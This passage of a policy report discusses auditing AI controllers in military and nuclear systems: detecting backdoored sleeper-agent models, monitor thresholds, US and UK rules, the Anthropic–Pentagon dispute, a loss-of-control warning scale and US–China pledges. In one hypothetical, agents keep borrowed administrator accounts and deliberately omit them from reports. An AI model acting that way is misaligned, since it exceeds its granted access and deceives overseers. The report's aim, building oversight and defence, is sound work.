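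Noise makes the test less decisive. If the monitor misreads one genuine response in ten, it might accept any result with at least 15 matches. A working sensor would then fail 1.1% of the time, and a recording would pass 2.1%. Requiring at least 30 matches in 40 changes lowers both error rates to below 0.2%.

As Al-Eryani notes, the method requires a monitor that can act on the equipment as well as read its measurements. A radar could vary its pulses and check the echoes, but a satellite that detects the heat of rocket motors has no signal to vary. The changes must also stay secret, because an adversary who could read them might be able to imitate the response.

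For language models, a similar method is to insert questions with known answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines such questions with a measure of how far an answer's meaning departs from a safe baseline. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives on a published backdoored model. The result is promising but covers only one model, and a compromised controller may still answer normally when a question lacks the trigger. The drift measure can detect the compromise only after the trigger has changed an answer, which may be too late for an air-defence battery.

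An auditor can inspect a model's internals only if the supplier provides the weights or lets the auditor examine them under supervision. An armed force would need to settle this in the contract, before it depends on the model.

The National Academies recommend that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the monitor detects the resulting failure. An armed force could go further by having one team plant a backdoor in a copy of the controller and asking auditors who know nothing about it to find it. The detection rate would apply only to backdoors like those the team planted, so the team should vary its methods between exercises.

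## What do current rules require, and who can check?

An auditor can use the methods described so far only if somebody has a duty to monitor the controller, the records are available and an officer has the authority to act on the result.

### American and British rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The first version, from 2012, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that it listed both malfunctions and enemy cyber attacks as causes. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

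The directive's most demanding checks are senior officials' reviews of certain autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the officials approved. This requirement works for declared software updates, but not for undeclared changes that an agent's memory causes.

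Many of the controllers discussed here don't need that senior review. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover a network-defence agent. It doesn't cover nuclear warning software either, because that software isn't a weapon. A battery that protects a base against sudden attack is exempt from the senior review if a human supervises it, but it still has to pass tests. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine requires crews to use them that way. A monitor could check whether crews follow that doctrine by recording which mode they select.

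On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new version by early October.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum therefore requires monitoring in service, but it doesn't specify how often to check, what to record or who may switch a system off. It leaves such details to later policies and a classified annex. It also ordered standard testing methods by 3 October, including methods for keeping high-security systems up to standard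 after fielding. Officials will publish these only "where appropriate".

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise safeguards in nuclear command, including the validation of orders and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy protects the steps after that decision, but a corrupted warning could mislead the president before any of them began.

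A bill that a Senate panel approved in 2026 is more specific about monitoring. It would require autonomous weapons to give their human controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An auditor investigating the loss of an airliner would need those records. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a proposed law on the same subject, would also make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, so Congress is considering oversight and faster adoption together.

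The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers a wider range of systems, including image recognition, command systems and decision-support tools as well as weapons, from early research to disposal. Throughout a system's life, the people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence justifies users' reliance on the system. When AI advises an operator, staff should also identify alternative sources of information, which addresses the problem of a crew that can't form its own view. However, staff can adapt requirements that a system can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. For AI already in service, they need to comply only as far as possible.

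| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate panel's bill | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible in service | Commanders and operators, who must use the weapon with appropriate care | Human operators, who must be able to supervise it | Risk owners, who must keep judging the evidence |
| What staff must record | Methods and data sources, in a form that others can audit | Target-selection data and logic | Reasons for choosing AI where the risk is major or above |
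| What prompts another look | A substantial modification | The present review process, which would become law | Duties continue as the system learns, changes or moves to a new use |
| How people can stop it | An ability to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways | A means of termination and a return to manual control | Clearly defined means of human control |

The rules in the last row require that somebody be able to stop the system, but they don't specify whether a battery commander may do so on a monitor's alarm alone or must ask headquarters first. Because a crew has only 160 seconds to decide, it needs a written answer before the missile appears.

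### Operators, testers and suppliers

In the earlier case of a battery controller that begins to rate slow aircraft as harmless, the crew has the logs, the testing authority has the results from before fielding, and the supplier knows what data it used to train the model. Investigators probably need all three to tell whether the cause is a new type of drone or poisoned training data. But each group has a reason not to share its information, because the logs reveal military operations, the test results reveal weaknesses and the training data are commercially valuable.

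A court case over Anthropic's Claude models shows this division in unusual detail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version that national security agencies use. A built-in safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Before each new model enters service, the department and outside cloud companies test it with realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic only responds to their feedback. It knows in detail how the model was trained but can't see how it behaves in military use.

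A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The AI services must also let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. But the instruction covers AI that helps write software, and a similar rule for fielded controllers would be more useful to an auditor.

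Outsiders have much less information. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, and the new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon didn't release it. The public learned of the change in June only because Bloomberg obtained a copy (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders can't test that assurance without knowing which decisions count as critical.

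Congress can demand more information than the public. US law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09, and to report to them each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But a list of approved weapons doesn't show how often their monitors missed a fault. The committees could ask for those figures in a classified report.

### Should the supplier have access after delivery?

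The same court case began as a dispute over who may control a deployed model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. An internal Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude could drift as Anthropic introduced new data.

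In August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model and deliver it for testing.

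This evidence resolves the concern about remote control, but not the concerns about an agent's growing memory or a backdoor present on delivery. The government conceded that Claude posed no greater risk in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so the concern about backdoors applies to every supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority focused on restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company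 that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic maintains that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

An auditor can measure how often a system refuses without settling the legal question. If 3,000 runs drawn from a declared set of missions produce no refusals, the true refusal rate for that set is probably below 0.1%. The supplier should declare its restrictions in advance so that they become part of the envelope and any refusal outside them counts as a deviation. Refusals matter even when there is no dispute over principles. In 2025 the US public health agency, the CDC, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial version.

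NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This closes one route for a compromise, since an intruder who broke into the supplier couldn't use the supplier's access to reach the battery.

It also slows support. A supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw has to tell the government and wait for approval before fixing it. If only the armed force sees the flaw, the supplier may never learn of it. A contract could reduce both problems by naming an official who can approve urgent repairs at any hour, and by letting cleared supplier staff examine selected logs on military premises. The armed force would still have to retest the repaired model, because a hurried repair could introduce a new fault.

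### A warning scale for loss of control

Different organisations could combine their evidence more easily if they described it in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals and gradual drift. It then defines five warning levels above normal operation:

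1. People observe an indicator only in research or controlled tests.
2. Isolated incidents occur in service, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
3. Several incidents in service show a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses.
4. Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, or measurable harm occurs.
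5. Control mechanisms fail fundamentally, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale.

Suppose a network-defence agent at one air base finishes a repair but keeps using an administrator account that staff lent it for the job. This is unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a single incident in service is level 2. A month later, two other bases find that their agents have done the same, which raises the case to level 3. Investigators then discover that all three agents deliberately left the accounts out of their reports. This is strategic concealment, which raises the case to level 4, although the agents' behaviour has not changed since the first day.

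The level therefore depends on how much people have found out. If each base classified its own incident and told nobody, all three incidents would stay at level 2. A force that adopted the scale would need one office that receives every report and has authority to act across all the bases.

The scale also doesn't distinguish a malfunction from a compromise. An intruder who had altered the agents' instructions could have caused everything in the example, and the right response would then be to search for the intruder as well as suspend the agents. The scale suits air defence less well, because a controller with a backdoor that makes it ignore missiles may show no indicator until the first missile hits, when the harm would take it straight to level 4. The scale could help a ministry track problems across many agents over months, but a battery's crew would still need a monitor with a threshold.

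### Pledges between states

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called this an important point of convergence, even as both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems.

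Both states could keep this pledge without monitoring anything. If a president ordered a launch because of a corrupted AI warning, a human would still have made the decision. To prevent such a launch, the states would have to make a promise about the warning system, such as keeping a route for raw sensor data that bypasses the AI.

Resolution 80/23, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025, is more relevant because it concerns the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it. The resolution isn't binding, so it can't oblige them to change their systems.

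A binding agreement would also need a way to verify compliance. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and both sides could check the measurement against an agreed standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no comparable measurement. Two controllers can run on identical computers and give identical answers in a demonstration even if only one has a backdoor. An inspector could compare a model file with an approved fingerprint, but the host could load a different file after the inspector left.

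The paper suggests measuring the computing power that states use for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This might reveal a large new training programme, but it wouldn't help audit a fielded controller, because a compromised copy uses as much computing power as a sound one. The paper also compares AI with biology, where the convention banning biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, partly because so many laboratories do research with both civilian and military uses. Military AI could be even harder to verify, since software develops quickly and has no physical form to inspect.

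Governments have their own reasons to resist. Disclosure could reveal vulnerabilities, which is a strong objection to sharing details of a monitor. A state that published its alarm thresholds would show an adversary how much it could change without being noticed. States could instead disclose that they have an independent monitor and how often they test it, which would reveal less but also prove less. Washington and Beijing are also wary of slowing their own programmes. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that President Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

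The same article describes two proposals from September 2026 designed to work within these limits. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed banning AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the term for very different degrees of autonomy.

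These limits concern actions, so a victim might see a violation but not whether anyone had ordered it. Jiang therefore also proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI's action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The "under investigation" option is useful because a government may not yet know what its own system did. OpenAI didn't know what its system had done when it first contacted Hugging Face.

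Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that existing US–China crisis lines work well. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She wrote that officials won't communicate until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, September). If either government still needs days to approve a reply, the channel could help explain an incident afterwards but could not stop two automated defences from escalating within minutes. The two governments could partly solve this by authorising duty officers in advance to send a standard message saying that their government did not order an action and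 is shutting down the system responsible.
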